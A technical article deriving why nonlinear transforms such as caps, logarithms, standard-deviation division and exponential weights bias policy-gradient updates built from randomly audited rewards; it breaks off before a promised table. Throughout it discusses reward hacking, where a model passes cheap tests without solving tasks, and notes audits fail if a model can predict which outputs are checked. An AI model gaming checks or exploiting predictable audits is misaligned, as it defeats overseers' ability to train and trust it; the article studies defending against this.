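# Why nonlinear transforms of an unbiased reward estimator yield biased policy updates

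## Spot-checked rewards and why they are right on average

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its outputs instead of showing it correct ones. The model in training (the policy) writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward usually comes from an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests. These quick checks are incomplete, and a model can learn to pass them without solving the task. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in a programming environment where an answer could define its own test function, which the grader then ran.

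A stronger check usually exists, such as a fuller test suite or a careful human reader, but it is too expensive to run on every output. The trainer can instead run it on a random fraction of outputs and scale up the rewards of that fraction to make up for the rest. The scaled rewards are right on average, and so is the training update if it uses them unaltered. Training code commonly alters them by capping large values or dividing by a measure of spread, which can change the direction of the average update.

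### Training by policy gradient

For a fixed prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy outputs y, and let r(y) be the true reward for y, which is the reward the expensive judge would give. The mean reward is μ = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over all possible outputs. When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, μ is the success rate. The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises μ fastest.

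Nobody can compute that sum for a language model, since the possible outputs are far too many. A line of calculus turns its gradient into something a trainer can sample. Because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y),

∇μ = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) s(y)].

Here s(y) = ∇log π(y) is the score of the output y, a vector pointing in the direction that makes y more likely, and E is the average over outputs drawn from the policy. The algorithm samples some outputs, multiplies each reward by its output's score, averages the products, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction of that average. The average is an unbiased estimator of the policy gradient, which means that it varies randomly but its expected value equals the gradient.

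In practice, trainers usually multiply an output's score by its advantage rather than its raw reward. They sample a group of G outputs for one prompt and compare their rewards. The simplest advantage is an output's reward minus the group's mean reward. This subtraction, called centering, gives below-average outputs a negative advantage, so the update makes them less likely, and it usually reduces noise. Centering shortens the expected update without changing its direction. The probabilities of all outputs always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and scores therefore average to zero under the policy. It follows that centering multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G. With eight outputs in a group, the expected update is an eighth shorter.

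### The audited reward

Suppose now that the trainer sends each output to the judge with probability p, the audit rate, and decides by a random draw once the output exists. The audited reward, written r̂, equals r/p if the judge sees the output and 0 if not. For a given output,

- mean: p · (r/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = r
- mean square: p · (r/p)² = r²/p
- variance: r²/p − r² = r²(1 − p)/p

The mean is exactly r at any audit rate above zero, however small. What a low rate costs is variance.

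If an output deserves a reward of 1 and the audit rate is 1%, its audited reward is 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The mean is 1, but the variance is 99, so the standard deviation is almost 10, about ten times the true reward. Averaging reduces this noise slowly. Over 10,000 outputs that all deserve a 1, the judge sees about a hundred, and the mean audited reward has a standard deviation of about 0.1. In a group of eight such outputs, there is a 92% chance that the judge sees none of them and all eight get a reward of 0.

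### Why the expected update is the true gradient

Put r̂ in place of r and the update from n outputs becomes

ĝ = (1/n) Σ r̂ᵢ s(yᵢ).

The spot-checked reward is random because the policy samples the outputs and the trainer samples the audits. The proof that the reward is right on average first averages over the audits, holding the outputs fixed.

Once y is fixed, its score s(y) is a fixed vector and can move outside the average, so E[r̂ s(y) | y] = s(y) E[r̂ | y] = r(y) s(y). This step is the first use of linearity, and it requires the reward to enter the update as a plain multiplier. Averaging over outputs as well gives E[r(y) s(y)], which is ∇μ by the formula above.

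The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so, by linearity again, the mean over all n outputs also has expectation ∇μ, even when the audits depend on one another. The expected update is the same whether a trainer audits whole groups or picks outputs one at a time, as long as each output has probability p of being audited.

The same argument covers centering, because a group mean is a sum divided by a fixed number. With the outputs fixed, the expected value of an audited reward minus its group's mean audited reward is the true reward minus the true group mean, which is the advantage a full audit would produce. Li and colleagues prove as a lemma that, with centered advantages, the expected gradient depends on an audit scheme only through each output's audit probability and the correction it receives when the audit catches it.

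Suppose a policy with one parameter, θ, gives the right answer with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and receives reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score is 1 − q for the right answer and −q for the wrong one. At q = ½, the true gradient is ½ × 1 × ½ = 0.25. If the judge checks every sample, the single-sample update is 0.5 half the time and 0 the other half. At an audit rate of 1%, the update is 50 with probability 1/200 and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.25, but their variances are 0.0625 and about 12.4. Spot-checking therefore needs 199 times as many samples for the same precision, but only about twice as many calls to the judge. This can be worthwhile when judging a sample takes far more resources than generating one.

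### Correcting a cheap reward

Giving a zero to every unaudited output throws away whatever the cheap check found out. A better scheme starts from the cheap reward, r_w (w for weak), and uses audits only to correct it. Unaudited outputs keep r_w. Audited ones receive

r_w + (r − r_w)/p.

The mean is r_w + p · (r − r_w)/p = r, as before, and the variance is (r − r_w)²(1 − p)/p. The noise now scales with the error in r_w rather than with r itself. Where r_w is correct, the output receives exactly r whether or not the judge scores it. Setting r_w to zero everywhere gives back the plain audited reward.

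A hack is an output that passes the cheap check but that the judge would fail. With r_w = 1, r = 0 and p = 0.01, its corrected reward is 1 if it isn't audited and −99 if it is, which averages to 0. If 60% of a policy's outputs are right, 5% are hacks and the rest fail both checks, auditing adds an average variance of 59.4 per output with plain audited rewards and just under 5 with corrected ones.

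Li and colleagues used this correction in an arithmetic environment where passing the test earned 1.2. They wanted hacks to earn −0.8 on average and audited 28% of the passing outputs, so a caught hack received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28, or about −5.94. Even at this fairly high audit rate, the training code receives a reward far outside the ordinary range.

The quantity measured on every sample need not be a reward. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) covers problems such as online shopping, where purchases are the target but many are recorded only weeks later, while clicks are available immediately. The method predicts the target from the signals that are always present, then adds the prediction error wherever the target is observed, divided by the probability of observing it. The paper's unbiasedness theorem holds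 even if the predictions are poor, though good predictions lower the variance.

### Where the idea comes from

Dividing by the probability of observation is a standard method in survey statistics. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published it in 1952 for samples in which some members of a population are more likely to appear than others. If a household had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, its answer counts 50 times, once for itself and 49 times for similar households that the survey missed. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator of a population mean divides each observed value by its probability of being observed, adds the results, and divides the total by the number of all items, observed or not. The audited reward is this estimator applied to model outputs. Dividing by the sum of the random weights instead of the number of items gives a self-normalized estimator, which is a ratio of two random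 quantities and is generally biased.

Random spot checks have a separate origin in writing on AI alignment. Christiano, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, proposed that people label a small random subset of the cases a deployed system handles and keep training on those labels. The random choice of whether to label a case is made after the system has acted. If the system cannot predict that choice, its behavior on labelled cases cannot differ noticeably from its behavior on the others, so good behavior in training carries over to the unlabelled cases. The title of Dai (2019), *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the same scheme.

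Christiano's proposal contains no 1/p weights, and it hardly needs them if every output has the same probability p of being audited. Omitting them multiplies the expected policy gradient by p, which amounts to a smaller step in the same direction. The weights matter when p differs between outputs, because the update would otherwise favor the outputs the trainer audits most often. They also matter when audits correct an easily computed reward that every output receives at full strength.

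Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* applies the inverse weight to a punishment. His example is a model that writes critical essays from a library too large for its overseer to search. The overseer checks each essay against a few randomly chosen books and, on finding plagiarism, imposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of finding it. A model that can recognize its own plagiarism can then predict that plagiarizing will lower its average reward, however rarely it is caught. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty." However, penalties with the same expected value can differ in how well they train a model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) held the expected fine fixed and got better results from frequent audits with small fines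 than from rare audits with large ones.

Deterring a forbidden action takes less information than keeping the reward unbiased, which requires the exact probability of detection. Saunders only needs the action's expected reward to fall below zero, and he notes that a lower bound on the detection probability is enough, since an overestimated penalty deters at least as well.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the weights for estimation in a method called projected audit correction. The method estimates the gradient of the probability of hacking, then pushes the policy against it. Each hack that an audit catches contributes its score divided by its audit probability, and every other output contributes zero. The sum is divided by the total number of generated outputs, as in Horvitz and Thompson's formula. Moya, Thornley and Lin prove that the estimate is unbiased over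 the sampling of outputs and the drawing of audits together.

### What the guarantee requires

The trainer has to know the audit probability. If it divides by 0.01 when the real rate is 0.008, every audited reward is 20% too low on average. A uniform error like this only shortens the step, but one that varies between outputs changes what the policy learns. The probability must also be above zero for every output whose true reward could differ from what it gets without an audit. No weight can make up for outputs that the judge never sees, and Moya and colleagues exclude them from their guarantee. They also warn that when probabilities are positive but tiny, the weights become so large in practice that an individual correction can fail to oppose hacking at all, even though the average correction does oppose it.

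Given the output, the audit draw must also be independent of the judge's verdict. Software can break this condition without anyone noticing. Suppose the judge runs programs under a time limit, and a logging script records every timed-out run as "not audited". If half of the audits that would have exposed a hack time out, a hack that should average 0 under the corrected reward averages 0.5, and training keeps rewarding it. The guarantee also fails if the model can tell in advance which outputs the judge will see, because the chance of an audit then depends on what the model writes. The draw should therefore come after the output.

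Finally, the audited reward is an unbiased estimate of the judge's average verdict, so it is right on average only if the judge is. Random errors that cancel out only add variance, but a systematic error becomes part of what the policy learns to maximize. Li and colleagues therefore assume a reliable judge and warn that one with blind spots would push the policy toward them.

Even when all of these conditions hold, the proof applies only if the trainer uses the audited reward unchanged or applies only linear operations to it, such as centering. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm Li and colleagues use for training, usually also divides each centered reward by its group's standard deviation, which a single caught hack at −5.94 can dominate. Other trainers cap the reward, which would make the rare 100 in the 1% audit much smaller but leave the 99 zeros unchanged. The proof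 does not establish the direction of the expected update if the trainer transforms the reward in either of these ways before multiplying it by the score.

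## Proof that only linear operations preserve unbiasedness

### Jensen's inequality

The mean of a function of a random quantity usually differs from the function of its mean. Johan Jensen proved in 1906 that if f is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward, then E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]) for every random variable X. For a concave function, which curves downward, the inequality reverses.

To see why, let X equal b with probability t and a otherwise, so that its mean is x = (1 − t)a + tb. The mean of f(X) is (1 − t)f(a) + t f(b), which is the height at x of the chord joining the points (a, f(a)) and (b, f(b)), while f(x) is the height of the graph itself. The graph lies below its chords if f is convex and above them if f is concave.

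For a given output, the audited reward is a variable of this kind, with the values 0 and r/p, so

E[f(r̂)] = (1 − p) f(0) + p f(r/p).

Suppose a trainer compresses large rewards with f(x) = log(1 + x), using the natural logarithm. If an output deserves a reward of 1 and the judge audits 1% of outputs, the estimated reward is 100 when the output is audited and 0 otherwise. The function turns the 100 into 4.62 and leaves the 0 unchanged, so the mean transformed reward is 0.046. If the judge checked every output, the transformed reward would always be log 2, or 0.693, which is 15 times as large.

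The logarithm would alter training even under a full audit, because the policy would maximize the mean of log(1 + r) instead of the mean of r. Random audits add a second distortion, the Jensen gap E[f(r̂)] − f(r), which depends on the audit rate.

### Why only a straight line is safe

Suppose that E[f(X)] = f(E[X]) for every two-point variable X with values in some interval. Take any a < b in the interval and any x between them. Set t = (x − a)/(b − a), and let X equal b with probability t and a otherwise. The mean of X is then x, so the assumption gives

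f(x) = (1 − t)f(a) + t f(b) = f(a) + (x − a) · (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a).

The right-hand side is a straight line in x. Since a and b can lie anywhere in the interval, the whole graph is one straight line, f(x) = αx + β. The proof does not require f to be continuous. In training, the constant β drops out of the expected update because scores average to zero, and a positive α changes only the length of the step.

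The assumption has to hold for every X, since a curved function can preserve unbiasedness for a particular X. *Bounds on the Jensen Gap, and Implications for Mean-Concentrated Distributions* (2017) gives the example of the sine function. If X is distributed symmetrically around zero, the mean of sin X is zero, which is also the sine of the mean.

Audited rewards are a narrower family than all two-point variables, because one of the two values is always 0. For non-negative rewards, the conclusion still holds if f must preserve unbiasedness at every audit rate. Writing x for r/p, this requires f(px) = p f(x) + (1 − p) f(0). Letting p run from 0 to 1 shows that f is a straight line between 0 and x, and x can be any positive number. If rewards can also be negative, f can have a kink at zero, because a plain audited reward never has the opposite sign to the true one. Corrected rewards do change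 sign, so a kink can bias them. For example, a hack that earns 1 or −99 at a 1% audit rate averages 0, but it averages 0.99 if the trainer replaces negative rewards with 0.

Differentiation is linear, like addition and scaling, and Huang and Jiang (2020) use this fact in *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient*. If a formula estimates a policy's mean reward without bias at all nearby parameter settings, the formula's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient.

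The converse of Jensen's inequality shows that no curved function preserves unbiasedness for every unbiased estimator, but it does not give the size of the bias.

### Estimating the gap

For a smooth function, the size depends on how sharply f curves and how widely X varies. Expand f around the mean m of X:

f(X) ≈ f(m) + f′(m)(X − m) + ½ f″(m)(X − m)².

The middle term averages to zero, which leaves

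bias ≈ ½ f″(m) × variance.

For an audited reward, this becomes ½ f″(r) r²(1 − p)/p. If f(r) = log(1 + r), the second derivative at r = 1 is −¼, so at p = 1% the formula gives a bias of −12.4. The exact bias is −0.65. A bias of −12.4 is impossible because log(1 + r̂) is never negative, so its mean cannot be below log 2 by more than log 2 itself, about 0.693.

The approximation fails because it uses the curvature at 1, while the audited reward is always 0 or 100. *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* (2026) proves a version that holds however far X is from its mean. If f″ stays between m and M over the whole range of X, the gap lies between m/2 and M/2 times the variance. From 0 to 100, the second derivative of log(1 + x) runs from −1 to about −0.0001, so the bias is between −49.5 and −0.005, a range too wide to be of much use at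 such a low audit rate.

Averaging before applying the function helps. The mean of n independently audited rewards for outputs that all deserve r has variance r²(1 − p)/(np), so the formula predicts a bias that shrinks roughly as 1/(np), where np is the expected number of audits. For the logarithm with r = 1 and p = 1%:

| Outputs averaged (n) | Expected audits (np) | Second-order formula | Exact bias |
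|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −12.4 | −0.65 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −1.24 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 1 | −0.124 | −0.119 |
| 1,000 | 10 | −0.0124 | −0.0124 |

In this example the formula becomes accurate at about one expected audit. Below that, averaging more outputs barely reduces the bias.

The order of averaging and taking the logarithm matters. If the trainer takes the logarithm of each audited reward first, averaging over more outputs reduces the noise but leaves the bias at −0.65. The trainer can average first for a quantity that outputs share, such as the mean reward on a prompt, but not for the rewards that multiply individual scores, because each output needs its own reward.

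### The same problem in meta-reinforcement learning

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy to adapt quickly to new tasks. An inner loop takes one or more policy gradient steps on a task, and an outer loop adjusts the starting point (or another setting, such as the reward) so that the adapted policy does well. With one inner step, the adapted parameters are an unbiased estimate of the result of an exact gradient step. But the outer loop evaluates a gradient at those parameters, and that gradient is a highly nonlinear function of them. Tang, Kozuno and colleagues (2021) explain the resulting bias in *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* with the same scalar argument: an unbiased X does not make f(X) unbiased unless f is linear.

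Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call this compositional bias and prove an upper bound on it. The bound rises with the noise of the inner gradient, the learning rate and the number of inner steps, and falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. It limits the average distance between the estimated and exact results, which is at least as large as the bias. For a smooth function, the bias itself can fall faster, in proportion to 1/n, as in the table.

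Liu and colleagues also measured the bias in small decision problems where they could compute the exact gradient, and it followed the predicted pattern. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they tested an algorithm that anticipates its opponent's next learning step. The algorithm failed with 128 samples for the inner gradient and succeeded with 1,024. Larger samples reduce noise as well as bias, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of bias.

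### Products, divisors and baselines

Multiplying two random quantities is also nonlinear. By the definition of covariance,

E[AB] = E[A] E[B] + Cov(A, B),

so two unbiased estimates have an unbiased product only if they are uncorrelated. Tang and colleagues point out that common meta-learning methods multiply an estimated matrix of second derivatives by an estimated policy gradient and assume that the product inherits their unbiasedness. It generally does not, because with a finite sample the two estimates are correlated.

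Dividing by D is the same as multiplying by 1/D. Suppose D is a measure of spread that the trainer computed from a separate set of outputs for the same prompt. It is then independent of the current output's reward and score, and

E[r̂ s/D] = E[1/D] · E[r̂ s] = E[1/D] · ∇μ.

By Jensen's inequality, E[1/D] is larger than 1/E[D] unless D is constant. But E[1/D] is the same positive number for every output on the prompt, so the expected update keeps its direction.

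If D comes from the same rewards that it divides, this argument fails. *DLER* (2025) works out the dependence for N rewards with independent, normally distributed noise of variance σ². If an output's own reward lies a distance ε from the true mean, the group's squared standard deviation is on average

[(N − 1)²σ² + (N − 1)ε²]/N².

In a group of eight, the expected group variance is 0.77σ² when an output's reward is exactly at the mean and 1.75σ² when it is three standard deviations away. A reward far from the mean increases its own divisor, so division shrinks it more than a reward near the mean.

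*REINFORCE++* (2025) uses the same model to prove that a normalized advantage is biased at any finite group size, meaning that its expected value does not equal ε. This criterion is stricter than a policy gradient needs, because dividing by a known constant would also violate it without changing the direction of the update. The dependence between the reward and the divisor is the more informative part of the proof.

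A baseline, which is a number subtracted from the reward, obeys the same rule. As Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show, a baseline b that is independent of the output adds no bias, because E[b s] = E[b] E[s] = 0. One such baseline is the mean reward of the other G − 1 outputs in the group. The full group mean also contains the output's own reward, so it is correlated with that output's score. Write the group mean as (1/G) Σⱼ r̂ⱼ and multiply it by the score sᵢ. For every other output j, E[r̂ⱼ sᵢ] = μ · 0 = 0, while the output's own term gives ∇μ/G. Therefore

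E[(r̂ᵢ − group mean) sᵢ] = ∇μ − ∇μ/G = (1 − 1/G)∇μ.

The covariance here is a multiple of the gradient, so centering only shortens the step. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), on training models to write GPU code over several turns, derives the same factor and removes it by leaving the output's own reward out of the mean. The factor depends on group size, so centering halves the expected update for a prompt with two outputs but reduces it by only a sixteenth for a prompt with sixteen. *ViRA* (2026) contrasts this constant factor with GRPO's division by a standard deviation that includes the output's own reward, which biases the estimate.

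The proof for centering also relies on scores averaging to zero. When an older version of the policy generated the outputs, trainers multiply each token's score by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and often clip that ratio. The weighted scores no longer average to zero. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group mean then generally introduces bias, unless the trainer also centers the scores.

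Nonlinear operations can also be applied after the rewards are computed. Li and colleagues note that their guarantee covers the gradient but not the parameter step, because gradient clipping is nonlinear, and so are adaptive optimizers, which rescale each parameter's step using the recent size of its gradients.

They also give a way to keep a nonlinear advantage formula without bias from random audits. Let A(weak) be the advantages computed from the cheap rewards and A(full) those computed after auditing every passing output in a group. The trainer audits the whole group with probability q and uses

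A(weak) + (Z/q)(A(full) − A(weak)),

where Z is 1 if the audit happens and 0 if not. The normalization takes place inside A, before the random weight, and the weight enters linearly. The expected result is exactly A(full). Normalizing again afterwards would bring the bias back. The method reproduces what a fully audited run with normalization would do, which is still not the plain policy gradient.

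### Scale, reweighting and direction

If a biased update has expected value c∇μ, with the same positive c on every prompt, its expected direction is correct and changing the learning rate corrects its length. Centering produces this kind of bias when all groups have the same size. Capping pass/fail rewards at a uniform audit rate also produces it, because only one nonzero value is possible.

If c varies between prompts, each prompt's contribution still points in the right direction, but the update follows the gradient of a weighted average of their success rates. Discarding groups can have this effect. Some trainers drop a group when all its rewards are equal, since every centered advantage is then zero. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that in the remaining, mixed groups, correct answers to a prompt with a success rate below ½ receive advantages that are too small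 on average. Correct answers are also overrepresented in those groups, so the total update for a hard prompt can still be too large.

If the trainer resamples each prompt until it gets a mixed group, the expected update is divided by the probability of a mixed group, 1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G, for success rate q and group size G. With eight outputs per group, this roughly triples the update for a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time and barely changes the update for one it solves 50% of the time. If the trainer instead replaces a dropped prompt with a new random one, hard prompts appear less often by the same factor, which cancels the increase and leaves only a change of scale common to all prompts.

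Most seriously, the logarithm changes the direction of the expected update on a single prompt. If three outputs have true rewards 1, ½ and 0, then at a 1% audit rate the logarithm gives the second output 85% of the first one's expected reward, compared with 58% under a full audit and 50% without the logarithm. The expected update still favors the first output but separates it much less from the second.

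Unequal audit rates can reverse the preference between two outputs. Suppose output A deserves a reward of 1 and the judge always audits it, while output B deserves a 2 and the judge audits it 1% of the time. After the logarithm, A's expected reward is 0.693 and B's is 0.053. If the policy has one parameter and picks each output half the time, the true gradient toward B is +0.25, but the expected update is −0.16. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also flip the sign. Li and colleagues calculate a case in which this division makes the average update slightly reinforce hacks.

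A single test covers all of these cases. For a small step of size δ along an update ĝ, the expected change in the objective J, the mean reward over all prompts, is

δ ⟨∇J, E[ĝ]⟩

to first order, where the brackets denote the inner product. If the inner product is positive, the average step improves the objective, even if the update is biased. A common change of scale always passes. Reweighting can fail when prompts compete for the same parameters. If two prompts have gradients of +3 and −2 along a shared parameter, their sum is +1, but doubling the second prompt's weight makes it −1.

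Any bias shorter than the true gradient passes the test, since it cannot cancel the gradient completely. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) proves that gradient descent can still reach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, if the bias never exceeds a fixed fraction below 1 of the gradient's length. The closer that fraction is to 1, the more steps it needs. A bias that does not shrink with the gradient is worse, because it eventually exceeds the gradient as training nears an optimum. Descent then generally reaches only a region around a stationary point, and it can even diverge. In the paper's example, the loss has slope 1 everywhere beyond x = 1. A constant bias of −2 changes the gradient there to −1, so descent moves away from the minimum forever, whatever the step size.

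For concave objectives, Petit, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2019) find in *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* that bias can speed up or slow down progress, depending on the sign of its inner product with the true gradient, and that variance also slows progress. Variance enters through the next term of the expansion, which can reduce the average improvement by up to ½Lδ² E‖ĝ‖², where L limits how fast the gradient changes. In the one-parameter example, the mean squared update is 12.5 with a 1% audit rate, compared with 0.125 under a full audit. The largest step for which this bound guarantees an average improvement is therefore 100 times smaller, even though the update is unbiased.

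## Exact results for clipping and other functions of a single reward

The previous section gave the mean of a function f applied to the audited reward of an output worth r. Call this mean the effective reward:

F(r) = (1 − p) f(0) + p f(r/p).

If the transformed rewards then multiply the scores, the expected update is E[F(r(y)) s(y)]. This is the exact policy gradient for the reward F(r), so training follows the gradient of the mean effective reward instead of the gradient of the mean of r. The two gradients point in the same direction for every policy only if F is an increasing straight line across the rewards that occur.

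### Caps

A cap replaces x with min(x, c). For non-negative rewards, the formula gives

F(r) = p · min(r/p, c) = min(r, pc).

At audit rate p, a cap of c on the audited reward acts on average like a cap of pc on the true reward. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a cap of 10 changes nothing under a full audit, but at a 1% audit rate it makes every reward above 0.1 count as 0.1 on average. Outputs worth 0.2 and 0.9 then have the same mean reward, so the expected update does not favor either over the other. At this audit rate, the cap leaves all the means intact only if it is at least 100, which is too high to change any reward.

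The cap also makes the rewards less noisy, but not relative to their size. An output worth 0.9 receives 90 or 0 without the cap and 10 or 0 with it, so the mean and standard deviation of its reward both shrink by a factor of nine. The cap helps when a batch mixes large and small rewards, because it stops a few large ones from dominating the total. Statisticians sometimes choose the cap that minimizes mean squared error.

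With a single audit rate and a function that never decreases, F never decreases either. The expected update therefore cannot shift the policy toward the worse of two outputs, but it can shift it toward the worse of two strategies. Suppose one strategy always produces outputs worth 0.2, while another produces outputs worth 0.9 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The second is better because its mean is 0.3. After the cap, the first averages 0.1 and the second 0.033. If one parameter controls the choice between them and the policy uses each half the time, the true gradient toward the second strategy is +0.025 and the expected update is −0.017.

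Clipping also changed the objective in reinforcement learning on Atari games, where no auditing was involved. Scores differ greatly between games, so early agents clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1 to let one step size work for all games. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if all nonzero rewards are larger than 1, clipping makes the agent maximize how often it scores instead of how much. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), this makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve, but results are good overall because many Atari games suit an agent that collects as many rewards as possible, whatever their size. Removing the clipping can even hurt performance, and *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives the example of Time Pilot, where an agent trained on unclipped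 rewards learned to go straight for a mothership worth many points.

A researcher who clips Atari rewards at 1 knows which rewards the clipping affects. With audited rewards, the threshold is pc, the audit rate times the cap. A trainer who halves the audit rate to save money therefore also halves the largest reward that training can distinguish, even if the cap stays the same.

### The pass/fail exception

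If every true reward is 0 or 1 and the audit rate is the same for all outputs, F has only two values to take, and a straight line passes through any two points:

F(r) = f(0) + p [f(1/p) − f(0)] · r.

The constant f(0) drops out of the expected update, which leaves

E[f(r̂) s] = p [f(1/p) − f(0)] · ∇μ.

The expected update has the correct direction for any function f with f(1/p) > f(0), however curved. At a 1% audit rate, a cap of 10 multiplies the expected update by 0.1, log(1 + x) by 0.046, and squaring by 100. When f(0) = 0, f also scales every individual reward by the same factor. The audited reward at this rate is always 0 or 100, so a cap of 10 divides every reward by 10, and raising the learning rate tenfold recovers the original gradient step exactly, including its noise.

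Random grading errors have the same property. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, study a checker that passes wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and fails right ones with probability ρ⁻. The average reward for an output is then

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r,

again a shifted and rescaled copy of the true reward. The direction on a prompt survives as long as the two error rates sum to less than 1. In their model the rates can differ between prompts, in which case the errors also change how much each prompt counts.

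The exception also covers a trainer who centers first and clips afterwards. An output's reward minus its group's mean equals (1 − 1/G) times the difference between its reward and the mean of the other outputs' rewards. If outputs are sampled and audited independently, the others' mean is independent of the output, so for any fixed value of that mean, the average clipped advantage is still a straight line in r, though its slope can depend on that value. In a group of eight with a 1% audit rate and clipping at ±10, if all the other audited rewards are 0, the average clipped advantage is 0.1 higher for a pass than for a fail. If one of them is 100, the others' mean is 14.3, and the clipped advantage averages −9.8 for a pass and −10 for a fail, a difference of 0.2. Clipping therefore gives more weight to prompts with higher success rates, but at this audit rate the effect is below 7%.

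### Adding a cheap reward

The exception fails once the trainer starts from a cheap reward r_w and uses audits to correct it, even if both checks are pass/fail. The effective reward then depends on two verdicts:

F = (1 − p) f(r_w) + p f(r_w + (r − r_w)/p).

With a 1% audit rate and clipping at ±10, the four kinds of output receive:

| Output | Cheap reward | True reward | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
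| Right, and passes the cheap check | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hack | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Right, but fails the cheap check | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Wrong, and fails the cheap check | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clipping does not change the proxy reward but removes about 90% of the correction. As a result, the expected update reinforces hacks much more than correct answers that the proxy check rejects. For hacks to average a reward of 0, the lower limit would have to be −99, the full correction.

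The same thing can happen at higher audit rates. In the arithmetic environment of Li and colleagues, the audit rate was 28% and a caught hack received −5.94. Replacing every reward below −2 with −2 would raise the average reward for hacks from −0.8 to 0.72 × 1.2 − 0.28 × 2 = 0.30, which is more than the 0.2 that a well-formed wrong answer earns.

Clipping does less harm when large values make up little of the total. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect of clipping on agents that receive a reward at every step equal to the change in their progress. Without clipping, these rewards add up to the final progress, so undoing a step and then redoing it earns nothing. Clipping at ±0.3 truncates one large loss but not the several small gains that make up for it, and in one example an agent ends up where it started with a reward of 0.3. Such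 cycles occurred in only 1.2–1.5% of 57,600 attempts at simulated household tasks, and the average error per attempt was −0.003 to −0.004. In a 1% audit, by contrast, the entire correction comes from the rare large values.

### Unequal audit rates

If the audit rate p(y) differs between outputs, so does the effective cap:

F(y) = min(r(y), p(y) c).

Suppose two outputs are both worth 1, and the judge audits the first half the time and the second 5% of the time. When audited, they receive rewards of 2 and 20. Under a cap of 5, the first output's expected reward is still 1, but the second's falls to 0.25. If the policy chooses between them with equal probability, the true gradient is zero, but the expected update is 0.19 toward the first output, which the judge audits more often. If the first output were worth only 0.3, the expected update would still favor it, even though the second is worth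 more.

A sensible auditor checks suspicious outputs more often, so a correct answer that looks suspicious would keep its full reward, while an equally correct but ordinary-looking one would lose three quarters of it. Training would then push the policy toward suspicious-looking answers solely because of the cap.

In each of these cases, the bias arises because the trainer divides by p before applying the function. Reversing the order removes it. If Z is 1 for an audited output and 0 otherwise, the reward

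f(r_w) + (Z/p)(f(r) − f(r_w))

has mean f(r), exactly what a full audit would give, and p can differ between outputs. This is the single-reward version of the group correction in the previous section. It does not help a trainer whose reason for clipping was the size of the corrections, however, since a caught hack at a 1% audit rate still receives −99.

### Exponential weights

Some algorithms replace the policy gradient with weighted imitation, which trains the model to reproduce its own outputs, with more weight on the better ones. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) weights each sampled action by exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage and the temperature β controls how strongly the weights favor high advantages. The paper derives this rule from the policy that improves expected reward the most while staying close to the old one. To get that policy, each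 action's old probability is multiplied by exp(A/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. An earlier method, reward-weighted regression, uses the reward itself in the exponent.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models that learn from another model's scores. *wd1* (2025) applied it to diffusion language models, which do not have to generate text from left to right.

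With an audited reward in the exponent, the mean weight is

F(r) = 1 − p + p exp(r/(pβ)).

Dividing an audited reward by the audit rate p has the same effect on its exponential weight as multiplying the temperature β by p. At p = 10% and β = 1, an output worth 1 has a weight of exp(10), or about 22,026, if the judge audits it and 1 if not. Its mean weight is about 2,204, compared with 2.72 under a full audit. For an output worth 0.5, the mean is 15.7 instead of 1.65. The better output therefore counts 140 times as much as the other on average, instead of 1.65 times as much.

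Suppose the old policy chooses between two outputs and writes the better one 1% of the time. One exact update with fully audited rewards raises that share to 1.6%. With a 10% audit rate, the same update raises it to 59%. This larger change is in the right direction, but it defeats the purpose of the temperature, which is to keep the new policy close to the old one. In a real batch, the result would also depend heavily on which outputs the judge saw.

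Caps and exponentials have opposite biases. A cap is concave, so by Jensen's inequality random audits can only lower its mean, and an exponential is convex, so they can only raise it. The table compares a cap of 5 with an exponential weight at temperature 1:

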